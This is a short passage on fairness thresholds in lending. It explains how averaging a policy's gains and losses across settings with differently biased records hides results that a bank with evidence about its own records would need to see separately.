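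The problem is worse when the settings differ in their kind of bias. In the earlier example with uncertain records, levelling up earned 4.8 less than a single threshold if the records were right and 1.5 more if they understated group B. A study with equal numbers of both settings would report an average loss of 1.65, while one with understated records in four-fifths of its settings would report an average gain of 0.24. The average depends on how many settings of each kind the researcher included, so a bank that has evidence about its own records needs the two results separately.
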